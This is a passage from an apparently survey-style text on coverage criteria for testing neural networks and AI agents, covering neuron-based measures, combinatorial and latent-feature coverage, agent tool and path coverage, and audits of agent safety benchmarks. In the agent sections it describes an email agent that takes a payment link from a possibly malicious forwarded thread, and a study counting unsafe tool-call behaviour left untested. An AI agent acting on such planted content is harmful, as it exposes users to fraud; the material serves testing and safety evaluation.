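This criterion is much harder to saturate. Each test reaches at most one section of each neuron, so n tests can cover at most n/k of the sections. The rescaling trick does not affect it either, because a neuron's range scales with its activations. But k, like the threshold, can be chosen freely, and the result depends on it. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, 10,000 test digits covered 64.5% of LeNet-1's sections with k = 1,000 and 37.3% with k = 10,000.

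The n/k limit also complicates comparisons between networks. The test suite for VGG-19, the larger photograph classifier, had 5,000 photographs, so with k = 10,000 it could cover at most 50% of the sections. It covered only 13.5%, which does not by itself show that VGG-19 is harder to cover.

*Neuron boundary coverage* is about the corner cases. Each neuron has two, an activation below its training range and one above it, and

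boundary coverage = corner cases reached / (2 × number of neurons).

*Strong neuron activation coverage* is the fraction of neurons whose activation goes above the upper end of their range in at least one test. Ma and colleagues measure these high activations separately because work on interpreting networks suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful learned patterns. In the toy network, A's activation of 10 in picture 3 is the only value outside a range, so boundary coverage is 1/6 and strong activation coverage is 1/3. No test can raise this network's boundary coverage above one half, because the lower end of each range is 0 and a ReLU neuron's activation cannot go below 0.

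Both figures are fragile because they depend on the most extreme training example. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's range at both ends by one standard deviation of its activations, LeNet-1's boundary coverage dropped from 43.3% to 8.7%. Usman and colleagues report 0.87% for a LeNet-1 on the same 10,000 test digits, without any widening. The two networks probably had different weights. The groups also seem to have counted different neurons, since Ma and colleagues list 52, while the neuron coverage figures of Usman and colleagues are all multiples of 1/42. A boundary coverage figure therefore means little without the exact network, the list of neurons and the data that set the ranges.

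Two more criteria from the same paper compare neurons within a layer. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. With k = 1, A is the most active in its layer for pictures 1 and 3, B is the most active for picture 2, and C is the only neuron in its layer, so coverage is 100%. The *top-k neuron patterns* are the different combinations of top-k neurons across all the layers. The toy pictures produce two, A with C and B with C. In a large network, nearly every input has its own pattern. Even with k = 1, 5,000 photographs gave 4,999 patterns in VGG-19, so the count is hardly more informative than the number of photographs.

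### Combinations within a layer

Except for the patterns, these criteria measure coverage of each neuron separately. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures coverage of combinations of neurons. The idea comes from testing software with many settings, where most faults involve only a few settings at a time. A tester who cannot try every combination of fifty on-off switches can still try all four combinations for every pair.

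In this scheme a neuron is on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise. For a chosen t, the tester lists every set of t neurons in a layer, each with 2ᵗ possible on-off states. There are then two ways to count:

- *t-way dense coverage* is the share of all these states that the tests reach.
- *t-way sparse coverage* is the share of sets for which the tests reach every state.

For t = 2, the first layer of the toy network has only one pair, A and B. The three pictures reach three of its four states (on-on, off-on and on-off), so dense coverage is 75% and sparse coverage is zero. In Ma and colleagues' example, four tests on a layer of four neurons reach all four states of four pairs, but only two states of the other two pairs. Dense coverage is therefore 20 of 24 states, or 83%, and sparse coverage is 67%. They also define *(p, t)-completeness*, the share of sets for which the tests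 reach at least a fraction p of the states. In their example, it is 100% for p = 0.5 and 67% for p = 1.

A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about two million pair states, far fewer than its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ complete on-off patterns. Every test puts each pair into one of its four states, so the first test alone gives 25% dense coverage.

Neurons differ from switches because a tester can set a switch directly but has to find an input that puts two neurons into a given state. Sometimes no sensible input exists. In the toy network, the off-off state requires 2u ≤ v and 2v ≤ u, and only a blank picture satisfies both. The toy network has a right answer for a blank picture, but a digit classifier does not, so a test that covered such a state in the classifier would have no label to check against.

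### Adapting MC/DC to layers

Sun and colleagues wanted a criterion that also considers how neurons influence each other, and took MC/DC as their model. Each neuron in one layer plays the part of a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. (They also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.) A neuron's *sign* says whether its sum, before ReLU, is negative. *Sign-sign coverage* lists every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if, between them:

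- the first neuron changes sign,
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and
- the second neuron changes sign.

The toy network has two such pairs, A with C and B with C. From picture 1 to picture 2, A and C change sign and B does not, so these pictures cover the first pair. No two of the three pictures cover the second pair, so sign-sign coverage is 50%. A fourth picture with u = 5 and v = 6 gives A, B and C activations of 4, 7 and 0. C's activation is 0 because its sum is −1.5. From picture 3 to picture 4, A keeps its sign while B and C change theirs, which covers the second pair and raises sign-sign coverage to 100%.

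In the burglar alarm, each pair of MC/DC tests differed in only one condition, so nothing else could explain the change in the siren. Here the other neurons only have to keep their signs. B keeps its sign from picture 1 to picture 2 but rises from 1 to 8. If only A had changed, C's sum would have been (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. If only B had changed, it would have been (7 − 8)/2 = −0.5. An MC/DC pair is meant to show which condition was responsible, but either change alone would have switched C off, so these two pictures do not show that it was A.

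Signs can also be too coarse. Between pictures 1 and 4, neither A nor B changes sign, but C goes from 3 to 0 and the answer changes. Sun and colleagues therefore added *value-sign coverage*, which requires that the first neuron's value change significantly, that no neuron in its layer change sign, and that the second neuron change sign. The tester decides what is significant. If a change of 2 is enough, pictures 1 and 4 cover both pairs, again without separating the effect of A from that of B. Two further variants, sign-value and value-value coverage, require a significant change in the second neuron's value instead of a change of sign.

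The four variants can give very different results. For LeNet-1 and its 10,000 test digits, Usman and colleagues measured coverage of 5.8% for sign-sign, 23% for value-sign, 63% for sign-value and 100% for value-value.

### Surprise relative to the training data

In 2019, Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed criteria that measure how unusual each test is for the network, compared with the training data, instead of using a list of neurons to cover. An input's *activation trace* consists of the activations it produces in a chosen layer. For picture 1 in the first layer of the toy network, the trace is (7, 1).

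*Likelihood-based surprise* depends on how crowded the training traces are around the new one. To estimate this, one places a small bell-shaped bump K on each of the n training traces and averages their heights at the new trace:

density(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(trace(x) − trace(xᵢ))
surprise(x) = −log density(x)

A test in a sparse region has a low density and hence a high surprise.

*Distance-based surprise* also takes the network's answer into account. It is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace with the same answer, divided by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different answer. Suppose the closest training picture with the answer "upper" has u = 3 and v = 2. Its trace is (4, 1), at a distance of 3 from the trace of picture 1. Suppose the closest "not upper" picture to that one has u = 2 and v = 3. Its trace is (1, 4), at a distance of √18,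 or about 4.24, from (4, 1). The surprise of picture 1 is then 3/4.24, or about 0.71. A surprise well above 1 means that the new trace is much further from the nearest training trace with the same answer than that training trace is from the nearest one with a different answer.

To compute *surprise coverage*, the tester chooses an upper limit for surprise, divides the scale below it into equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and ten buckets, picture 1 covers the bucket from 0.6 to 0.8. A full score requires tests that range from ordinary to strange, which is a sensible goal. But a bucket can easily be a mixed cell, since a smudged 4 and an oddly slanted 7 may be equally surprising.

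Yuan and colleagues found the limit and the number of buckets hard to tune separately. They also object that both kinds of surprise take too much computation, because they compare every test with all the training traces. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the distance-based version took more than twelve hours for a single test suite.

### Causal coverage and neural coverage

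Two newer criteria, both from 2023, use statistics of the whole suite. The units of *causal coverage* are the connections between neurons in adjacent layers. According to Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a tool tries to recover each connection from the tests' activations alone, and

causal coverage = connections recovered / all connections.

To check a connection from x to y, the tool has to rule out the possibility that they vary together only because of x's neighbours. It calculates how strongly each neighbour varies with x, scales the neighbours down in proportion, recomputes y from the scaled values, and runs a statistical test for whether the new y still depends on x. Checking many connections can take a lot of computation, so Ren and colleagues used only three layers.

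In the toy network, A has a single neighbour, so the procedure scales B down to zero. The recomputed activations of C are 3.5, 0 and 5, which follow A exactly, and a larger suite with the same pattern would recover the connection. For the connection from B, the procedure sets A to zero instead. C is then zero for every picture, so no suite can recover the connection, although B affects C. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the procedure would scale most neighbours down only slightly, so this extreme case arises from the toy network's small size. The result still depends on the statistical test as well as the network, and the procedure does not guarantee that a connection that passes with 100 inputs will also pass with 200.

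Yuan and colleagues proposed *neural coverage*, or NLC, after drawing up eight requirements for a good criterion. Four require it to use properties of the activations in a layer, namely their continuous values, their correlations, and the shape and density of their distribution. The other four are practical. The criterion should be able to use knowledge from the training data, run as fast matrix operations, update with little computation when a test arrives, and have no settings for the user to choose. By their count, no earlier criterion met all eight.

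NLC measures how widely the activations spread. The variance of one neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means, and is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls. For a layer of m neurons, these numbers fill an m × m table, the covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the entries, divides by m², and sums over the layers:

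NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

On the first three toy pictures, the variances of A and B are 17.6 and 12.7, and their covariance is −14.7. The first layer contributes (17.6 + 12.7 + 2 × 14.7)/4, or 14.9. Adding C's variance of 4.2 gives an NLC of 19.1.

### What makes a number a coverage measure

When someone adds a test to a suite for ordinary code, a branch can go from uncovered to covered but never back. The fourth toy picture shows that NLC lacks this property:

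| Criterion | Pictures 1–3 | Pictures 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4-multisection coverage | 58% | 67% |
| Boundary coverage | 17% | 17% |
| 2-way dense coverage, first layer | 75% | 75% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 50% | 100% |
| NLC | 19.1 | 17.2 |

The picture that completed sign-sign coverage, and that lies close to the line between the two answers, lowers NLC by a tenth.

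Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC therefore does not qualify as a coverage criterion. (Two of the authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to propose surprise coverage.) They set out three properties that a coverage measure f should have:

- *Monotonicity*: if suite Y contains every test in suite X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
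- *Order independence*: running the same tests in a different order gives the same value.
- *A known maximum*: the tester can tell how much remains to be covered, and when to stop.

Their example has one neuron and two tests with activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the larger suite still contains both original tests and the new ones may well be interesting boundary cases.

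As Ren and colleagues note, the variance drops when a new activation is within about one standard deviation of the current mean. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, roughly two out of three ordinary tests fall within that range.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the value only when a test would increase it. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, if the tests with ±10 come first, NLC is 100 and the program ignores the other two. If the tests with ±5 come first, NLC is 25, and the tests with ±10 then raise it to 62.5.

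Kim and colleagues measured the effect of test order in practice by running the standard test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, through three networks each, in twenty random orders. Depending on the network, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These gaps are much smaller than in the four-test example, and a tester who always keeps the same order gets the same value every time. However, a difference of a few per cent between two suites could come from the order alone, and inserting one test early in a suite can change which later ones count.

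The update rule also changes what the number means, since it discards typical tests and keeps unusual ones. Ren and colleagues calculated NLC for 5,000 correctly classified texts on the language model Llama-2 and got 0.18 without the rule and 0.66 with it.

NLC also has no maximum. Doubling the weights into B and halving the weight out of it, which changes no answers, raises the toy network's NLC from 19.1 to 35.9. The arbitrary scale also affects how much each layer counts. In all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer made up more than 89% of the total, so the other layers had little effect on it. Yuan and colleagues had set out to combine information from all the layers, although the last ones arguably hold the most meaningful features. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, as code coverage tools do for each file.

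Kim and colleagues also point out that adding up the absolute covariances loses the structure of the matrix. They give two matrices for three neurons that both add up to 16. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, while in the other, only the first and third vary together. The *determinant*, the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, is 56 for one and 48 for the other. They prefer the determinant because it measures the volume over which the activations spread, although it takes longer to compute. They concede that it does not solve the main problems, since it too can fall when tests are added and has no upper limit.

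Another drawback for large layers is that the determinant is always zero if a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons, because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. It is also zero if any neuron has the same output on every test, however many tests there are.

Criteria with discrete units avoid the first two problems if the list of units is fixed before testing starts. Once a test has reached a section, that section stays covered regardless of later tests or the order in which tests are run. However, someone has to choose a threshold or a number of sections, and Yuan and colleagues wanted to eliminate these settings. Kim and colleagues see a conflict between the need for a stopping rule and two of the eight requirements, continuous values and no settings. They leave open whether a criterion could satisfy all of these, and mention measures of volume as one possibility.

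One simple continuous measure is the distance between a neuron's lowest and highest activation. For ±10 and ±5 it is 20 in any order, and a new test can never reduce it. It also needs no threshold. But it ignores everything between the two extremes, so thousands of varied tests in the middle would add nothing, and it has no maximum unless someone sets one, such as the range in the training data. Giving credit for the middle requires deciding which differences count, which brings back the sections.

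Yuan and colleagues suggest that testers try to make NLC as large as possible, and treat a plateau as a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. But a plateau may only mean that the new tests resemble the old ones. If someone tests the digit classifier only on 4s, the value will level off even though no 9 has been tested. Kim and colleagues accept that a measure without a maximum can still help a program search for new tests, because only increases matter in that search.

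Full coverage is not always attainable on measures with a nominal maximum of 100% either. Half of the toy network's boundary cases are impossible, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is usually impractical for ordinary code too. But a tester can examine each uncovered section or pair and either find an input for it or remove it from the list, whereas an NLC of 19.1 provides no list of uncovered cases to examine.

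### Units, tokens and cost in a transformer

Most of these criteria were designed for image classifiers that produce one activation per neuron for each input. Applying them to a transformer requires first deciding what counts as a neuron. Each transformer block has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of both modules as neurons, along with the values just before each module's final set of weights. They exclude the queries, keys and values, which are intermediate numbers the attention module uses to combine information across tokens. Including them would change the coverage figure for the same tests.

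Many of these units do not pass through ReLU and can have strongly negative activations. An activation of −10 may then influence the output as much as +10, but plain neuron coverage counts a unit as active only when its value is above zero.

A transformer also computes a separate activation of each unit for every token. Ren and colleagues average these over the input, which gives one stable number for each text. The average can hide a large activation on a single token, which a tester would want to know about. If a unit has an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 99, its average is 0.1, below any of the thresholds they used. Taking the maximum would give 10, but longer texts would cover more units because they contain more tokens. Counting every token position as a separate unit would make the number of units depend on the length of the text.

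The criteria still saturate easily at this scale. With 5,000 texts for classification tasks, Ren and colleagues measured the following on Llama-2 and on BERT, an earlier language model from Google:

| Criterion | Llama-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% |
| 10-multisection coverage | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 100-multisection coverage | 87.5% | 93.0% |
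| Boundary coverage | 45.0% | 49.6% |
| Causal coverage | 1.7% | 2.7% |

The same texts cover nearly all of Llama-2 or less than 2% of it, depending on the criterion.

Computational demands rule out some criteria. Plain neuron coverage needs one comparison per neuron for each test, and one stored bit per neuron. Multisection coverage also needs a pass through the training data and k records for each neuron. NLC stores a covariance matrix for every layer, so its memory grows with the square of the layer's width. A layer of 10,000 units needs 100 million entries, or about 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Sign-sign coverage compares tests in pairs and must check neurons in adjacent layers for each pair; 5,000 texts make about 12.5 million pairs. Ren and colleagues left out sign-sign, top-k and combinatorial coverage because of their computational demands.

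All these measurements require access to the activations, so Ren and colleagues could test only models whose weights are public. Someone limited to a company's website or API sees only the input and output text and cannot compute any of the criteria above.

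## Coverage of inputs, scenarios and agent behaviour

A tester who cannot see a network's activations can still describe its inputs by features such as the slant and thickness of digits, the weather and traffic in road scenes, or the tools an agent's tasks require. Coverage can then measure which of these features, or combinations of them, the tests include.

### Every combination of a few features

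Suppose that 20 features describe the inputs and each has 5 possible values. Trying every complete combination would take 5²⁰ tests, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. *Combinatorial coverage* requires much less. The tester chooses a small number t and lists every combination of values of any t features. Then

t-way coverage = listed combinations that occur in at least one test / all listed combinations.

With k features of v values each, the list has C(k, t) × vᵗ entries, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of k. For k = 20 and v = 5:

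| t | Sets of t features | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests conceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 4,750 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 142,500 | 125 |
| 6 | 38,760 | about 606 million | 15,625 |
| 20 | 1 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |

The suites can be so much shorter than the lists because each test covers 190 pairs. The last column gives the minimum number of tests, vᵗ, because any t features have vᵗ combinations of values and each test can include only one of them. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that real suites need up to two or three times this minimum. If all values are equally likely, 100 random tests cover about 98% of the pairs and 55% of the triples on average.

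In the burglar alarm example, the siren should sound if (motion and armed) or panic. Four tests cover every pair of values: all three conditions true, only motion true, only armed true, and only panic true. They catch both of the faulty programs that the MC/DC tester had to choose between. But a siren connected only to the panic button also passes all four, because it fails only when there is motion, the system is armed and nobody presses the button. Only 3-way coverage guarantees a test of that combination of three values.

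### How many factors a failure takes

If every failure in a program depended on at most t features, and each feature had only a few discrete values, full t-way coverage would be as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues therefore counted how many conditions it took to trigger known failures. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device failure that required two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute.

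Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs was less effective on a NASA spacecraft's planning software, where it revealed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the software's engine and interfaces. NIST's *Our Research Program*, a later summary from the US standards institute, states that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables.

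This is good evidence, though it comes from failures that somebody found and could explain. The medical study began with 342 recalls, and 233 of them lacked the information needed to count the conditions. A failure that requires nine conditions is also less likely to be found. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and that features with many values have to be grouped into classes whose members behave alike. This grouping again relies on the uniformity hypothesis.

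In ordinary code, a few factors are usually enough to trigger a failure because programmers write conditions such as "altitude is 0 and flow is below 2.2" and seldom combine ten of them. A neural network has no such conditions, and every input number can affect every answer. In the weighted-sum classifier that mistook a 4 for a 9, each altered pixel lowered the sum by 0.002, so the sum reached zero only after 500 pixels had changed. Testing pixels in pairs or sixes would not have found that failure.

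The argument that failures depend on only a few factors is stronger when the factors are meaningful features. For example, a network may misread 4s with a closed top and a thick stroke, a two-way combination, because the training data had hardly any. But it probably won't misread all of them. If it misreads 5%, a single test of that pair will most likely pass, and a 90% chance of seeing a failure takes 45 tests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) raises the same concern about models with random outputs, and adds that inputs in use may come from a different domain than the test inputs. The NIST counts are for ordinary software, so a limit of six factors is only a guess for learned systems.

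### Features learned by a generative model

Combinatorial coverage needs a list of features, and nobody writes one for a million photographs. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, get the list from a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained on the same data as the system under test. Its encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, the *latent code*, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes each number towards a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The procedure has six steps:

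1. A filter rejects pictures unlike the training data. It trains the encoder a little further on the new picture alone, and rejects the picture if this makes the model fit it much better.
2. The encoder turns each remaining picture into its latent code.
3. The tester drops the numbers that hardly vary from one picture to the next, since they carry no information.
4. A second filter rejects codes unusually near to or far from the centre of the distribution. The tester decides how much of the distribution to keep, perhaps 95% for a harmless application and 99.999% for a critical one.
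5. The tester cuts the range of each number into intervals of equal probability.
6. A program counts the t-way combinations of intervals that the tests reach, and divides by the number that are possible after step 4.

One worked example of input coverage uses 64 × 64 pictures of simple shapes that vary in horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Of four test pictures, the filter rejects one that is entirely black. The autoencoder produces ten numbers for each picture, but five are dropped because they hardly vary. The range of each remaining number is divided into four intervals, with cuts at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Each interval counts as a one-way unit, which makes 20 in total. The three accepted pictures reach 11 of them, so coverage is 55%. Counting pairs of intervals from different numbers would give 160 units, of which three pictures could cover at most 30,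 or 19%.

The list of missing intervals is useful because the decoder can turn a latent code into a picture. Dola and colleagues chose two codes that contained all nine missing intervals and decoded them to complete the one-way coverage. Dola's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* develops this method into a test generator that reaches 100% coverage. The generator works from the same list that the measure uses, which makes this figure less impressive.

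In experiments on three data sets, Dola and colleagues found that test suites with higher coverage contained more inputs that revealed failures. Their measure was also more sensitive to differences between suites than neuron-based criteria were. That result changed little with a different kind of autoencoder.

The figure still depends on the autoencoder and on the two filters. In one model of clothing pictures, one number in the code varied just enough to pass the threshold in step 3, but nine of its twenty intervals contained almost no pictures, so full coverage was unattainable. More seriously, an autoencoder can rebuild a picture quite well while losing a detail that decides the answer. For example, the gap at the top of an open 4 occupies only a few pixels. If the encoder ignores it, open and closed 4s get nearly the same code, and a test of one counts as covering the other.

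The autoencoder also learns from the same data as the classifier. It can combine familiar features in new ways, such as a rare slant with a rare thickness, which is an advantage over counting training pictures. But if the data contained no digits on coloured paper, the autoencoder has no number for the colour of the paper, and the filter in step 1 will probably reject such pictures as foreign. The filter improves the measure by rejecting television static, but it can also hide valid pictures of a kind that the training data lacked, on which the classifier is likely to fail.

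### Road scenarios and feature maps

For automated driving, people usually choose the features themselves. Developers call the conditions in which a car may drive itself its *operational design domain*. They commonly list those conditions, add the kinds of event that can happen, and then vary exact speeds and distances, mostly in simulation. A small grid might look like this:

| Feature | Values |
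|---|---|
| Road | motorway, country road, city street, roundabout |
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Surface | dry, wet, icy |
| Event | none, car cuts in, car ahead brakes, pedestrian crosses, object in lane |

The grid has 720 complete scenarios and 143 pairs of values, of which 142 are possible, since rain cannot occur with a dry surface. Covering these pairs takes at least 20 tests, because four kinds of weather and five events make 20 pairs and each test covers only one of them. The impossible pair also rules out 60 complete scenarios, but a simulator could easily run the other 660 and report 100% coverage.

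Each of these scenarios is still a mixed cell. In one, a pedestrian crosses a wet city street at night in the rain. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the car stops in time and the scenario counts as covered. If the distance is 20 metres, the car hits the pedestrian, and whether that is a failure depends on whether the car should have been going more slowly. The grid does not include distance, speed or dark clothing. It also has only one event per scenario, so it omits cases such as a pedestrian crossing just after another car has cut in. Kuhn and colleagues expected combinatorial testing to be weaker for such sequences of events.

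A *feature map* uses the same kind of grid to show what a search has found. For handwritten digits, the tester might put stroke thickness on one axis and slant on the other, with ten intervals each. The search changes existing digits, places each new one in its cell, and keeps the digit in each cell that comes closest to making the classifier fail. An empty cell means either no such digit exists or the search has not found one yet. Dola and colleagues describe DeepHyperion as a test generator that searches in this way for inputs close to those that reveal failures, and note that it needs human experts to identify the features. In return, people can understand the result. A developer can collect more "thick digits that lean left", but would not know what to collect for "interval 3 of latent number 7".

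### Tools, paths and states of an agent

A tester can measure coverage of an agent's inputs or of the long sequences of actions it takes. Bhardwaj (2026) proposes five coverage measures in *AgentAssay*.

*Tool coverage* is the number of different tools that the agent called during the tests, divided by the number available to it.

*Path coverage* treats each run as a sequence of steps, where a step records the kind of action and the tool used, if any. It is the number of different sequences observed, divided by an estimate of how many exist. The estimate comes from ecology, where researchers use it to guess how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests show d different paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, then

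estimated number of paths = d + f₁²/(2f₂).

Suppose that 100 runs follow 12 different paths, six of them once and three twice. The estimate is 12 + 36/6 = 18, so coverage is 67%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to 13 + 49/6, or about 21.2, and coverage falls to 61%. A coverage measure should not fall as runs are added, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that this one can. The drop makes statistical sense, because a new path is evidence that there are others, but it makes the figure awkward to use as a target.

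*State coverage* starts from a simplified description of the agent's situation, such as its place in the workflow and the values it has stored. With s different descriptions observed,

state coverage = 1 − e^(−s/λ),

where λ is the number of states the tester expects. If λ is 50, then 50 states give 63% and 100 states give 86%. If the tester had expected 100 states, the first 50 would give only 39%. No number of states gives exactly 100%.

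*Boundary coverage* is the share of the tools' limits that the tests have tried, such as a payment of zero or a message of the maximum length. *Model coverage* is the share of the agent's intended language models that the tester has used. Bhardwaj takes the geometric mean of the five measures, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero.

Tool coverage is the easiest of these to satisfy. A single run of ten calls can cover all of an agent's ten tools, but those tools allow 100,000 possible sequences of five calls. Bhardwaj notes that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. A user wants an agent to deal with an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right thread but takes the link from a second, forwarded thread that may be malicious.

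Suppose this agent has four tools, for searching mail, reading it, replying and paying. A test with a single invoice in the mailbox calls all four, which gives 100% tool coverage, and passes. In the failing case the agent calls the same tools in the same order, so neither tool coverage nor path coverage changes. Boundary coverage does not help because a payment link has no minimum or maximum. State coverage would show the difference only if the testers had recorded which thread the link came from.

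### An audit of tool-call safety tests

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how many unsafe cases the existing safety tests for agents leave out. They could not list all unsafe behaviour, so they measured how well rules drawn from a benchmark, a published set of test cases, prevent unsafe behaviour in new cases. A language model wrote a rule for each unsafe case in the benchmark, stating what the agent must or must not do. They reduced these rules to a short list that still prevented every unsafe outcome in the benchmark. Another model then made up sequences of tool calls that might go wrong and turned them into 500 realistic tasks. The researchers added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and removed each task that the agent now handled safely. The *uncovered rate* is the share of the 500 tasks that remained unsafe under all the rules.

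They applied this to four environments, such as email or travel booking, from each of three benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rate ranged from 12.8% for financial tasks to 78% for a set of utility tools. Their headline figure, that benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, holds on average, but the rate was below 20% in 17 of their 36 combinations of environment and model.

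The email environment shows how much the result depends on things other than the benchmark:

| Agent's model | Source of new tasks | Judge of safety | Uncovered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | tool-call sequences | fine-tuned Qwen | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | tool-call sequences | GPT-4.1 | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | direct request to a model | fine-tuned Qwen | 31.8% |
| GPT-5 | tool-call sequences | fine-tuned Qwen | 9.8% |

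Every row uses the same benchmark, but the uncovered rate also depends on the model. A stronger model applies the benchmark's rules to more new situations, and would also have handled some of the tasks safely without them. The rate therefore doesn't measure what share of all unsafe behaviour a benchmark covers. Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does, since they regard the space of unsafe interactions as unbounded. Measuring the rate still reveals concrete failures that the benchmark's rules did not prevent, and a developer can use those however the percentage is interpreted.

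### The code around the model

In the invoice case, the program around the model, called the *harness*, correctly carried out the calls it received. But the harness can fail too. For example, it may look up a tool by the name the model wrote and crash if the name is misspelled. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agents with between about 13,000 and 851,000 lines of code each, and ordinary coverage tools work on all of this code. Bhardwaj's argument that agents have no source code in the traditional sense is true only of their prompts and weights.

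Xiong and colleagues traced which parts of the harness depend on the model's output, and measured how well the developers' own tests exercised them. They also planted small faults there and counted how many the tests caught, a share known as the *mutation score*:

| Model-dependent code | Lines covered | Branches covered | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten agents | 44% | 41% | 34% |
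| Kimi Code (highest) | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| RD-Agent (lowest) | 5% | 7% | 4% |

They then inspected 700 branch conditions by hand. The tests had tried every outcome of about 26% of these, some outcomes of 25%, and no outcomes of the remaining half. Coverage was best where the possible inputs were explicit. The tests fully covered half of the checks on whether a policy permits an action, but only 14% of the conditions that coordinate the agent's steps. Those conditions depend on everything that has happened in the run so far.

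All ten projects replaced the language model with prepared responses in many of their tests. Such tests are repeatable and need little compute, but the responses have to look like real ones and fit the state of the program. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's high coverage to reusable helpers that produce these responses, and they built a generator that helps a language model write similar tests for the other agents. Filling gaps in coverage this way revealed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. However, tests with prepared responses can cover 100% of a harness's code even if the real model still picks the wrong payment link.

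### The feature nobody listed

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, and that developers rely on project-specific judgements. They suggest measuring coverage of prompts, memory, delegation between agents and effects on the environment, as well as tools. Each addition would close a gap, but somebody would have to decide which differences in memory or delegation count, and a feature missing from the list would never show up as uncovered.

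The earlier example with 20 features shows how large the omission can be. Suppose a suite covers all 4,750 pairs, but nobody listed a 21st feature, also with five values, such as which scanner produced the picture. If every test picture came from the same scanner, reported coverage is still 100%. But if the five scanners are equally common in use, 80% of real inputs come from scanners that were never tested, and no test can reveal a fault that affects only those four.

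Even adding the feature lowers coverage only to 92%, because the list grows by 500 pairs to 5,250 and the suite already covers 100 of the new ones. A manager who sees that figure would be unlikely to guess that four out of five users have untested equipment.

Code coverage has a similar weakness, because a tool cannot list a branch that the programmer forgot to write. But the tool can at least list the existing branches from the program's code. Testers have no such text for inputs and agt behaviour, and any list they make can go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that established methods need a space of behaviour that testers can divide up or bound well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Agents choose their sources and tools while they run and keep memories between sessions,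 so an agent may differ from the one that was tested even if nobody has changed it.

With a learned latent code, people have to think of fewer features themselves, but the code captures only differences that its training data contain. Records of real use can also reveal missing features. If one input in a hundred comes from an unfamiliar scanner, a random sample of 300 real inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even if nobody has thought of scanners. Someone still has to notice what is unusual about that input, and a sample of 300 is very unlikely to include a condition that occurs once in a million inputs.

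## Whether higher coverage means more failures found

Coverage is a good way to judge a test suite only if suites with higher coverage tend to find more failures. Researchers can check this by measuring the coverage of many suites and counting the faults each one finds. In ordinary programs, coverage and the number of faults found usually rise together, but both also rise with the number of tests.

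### Suite size in ordinary code

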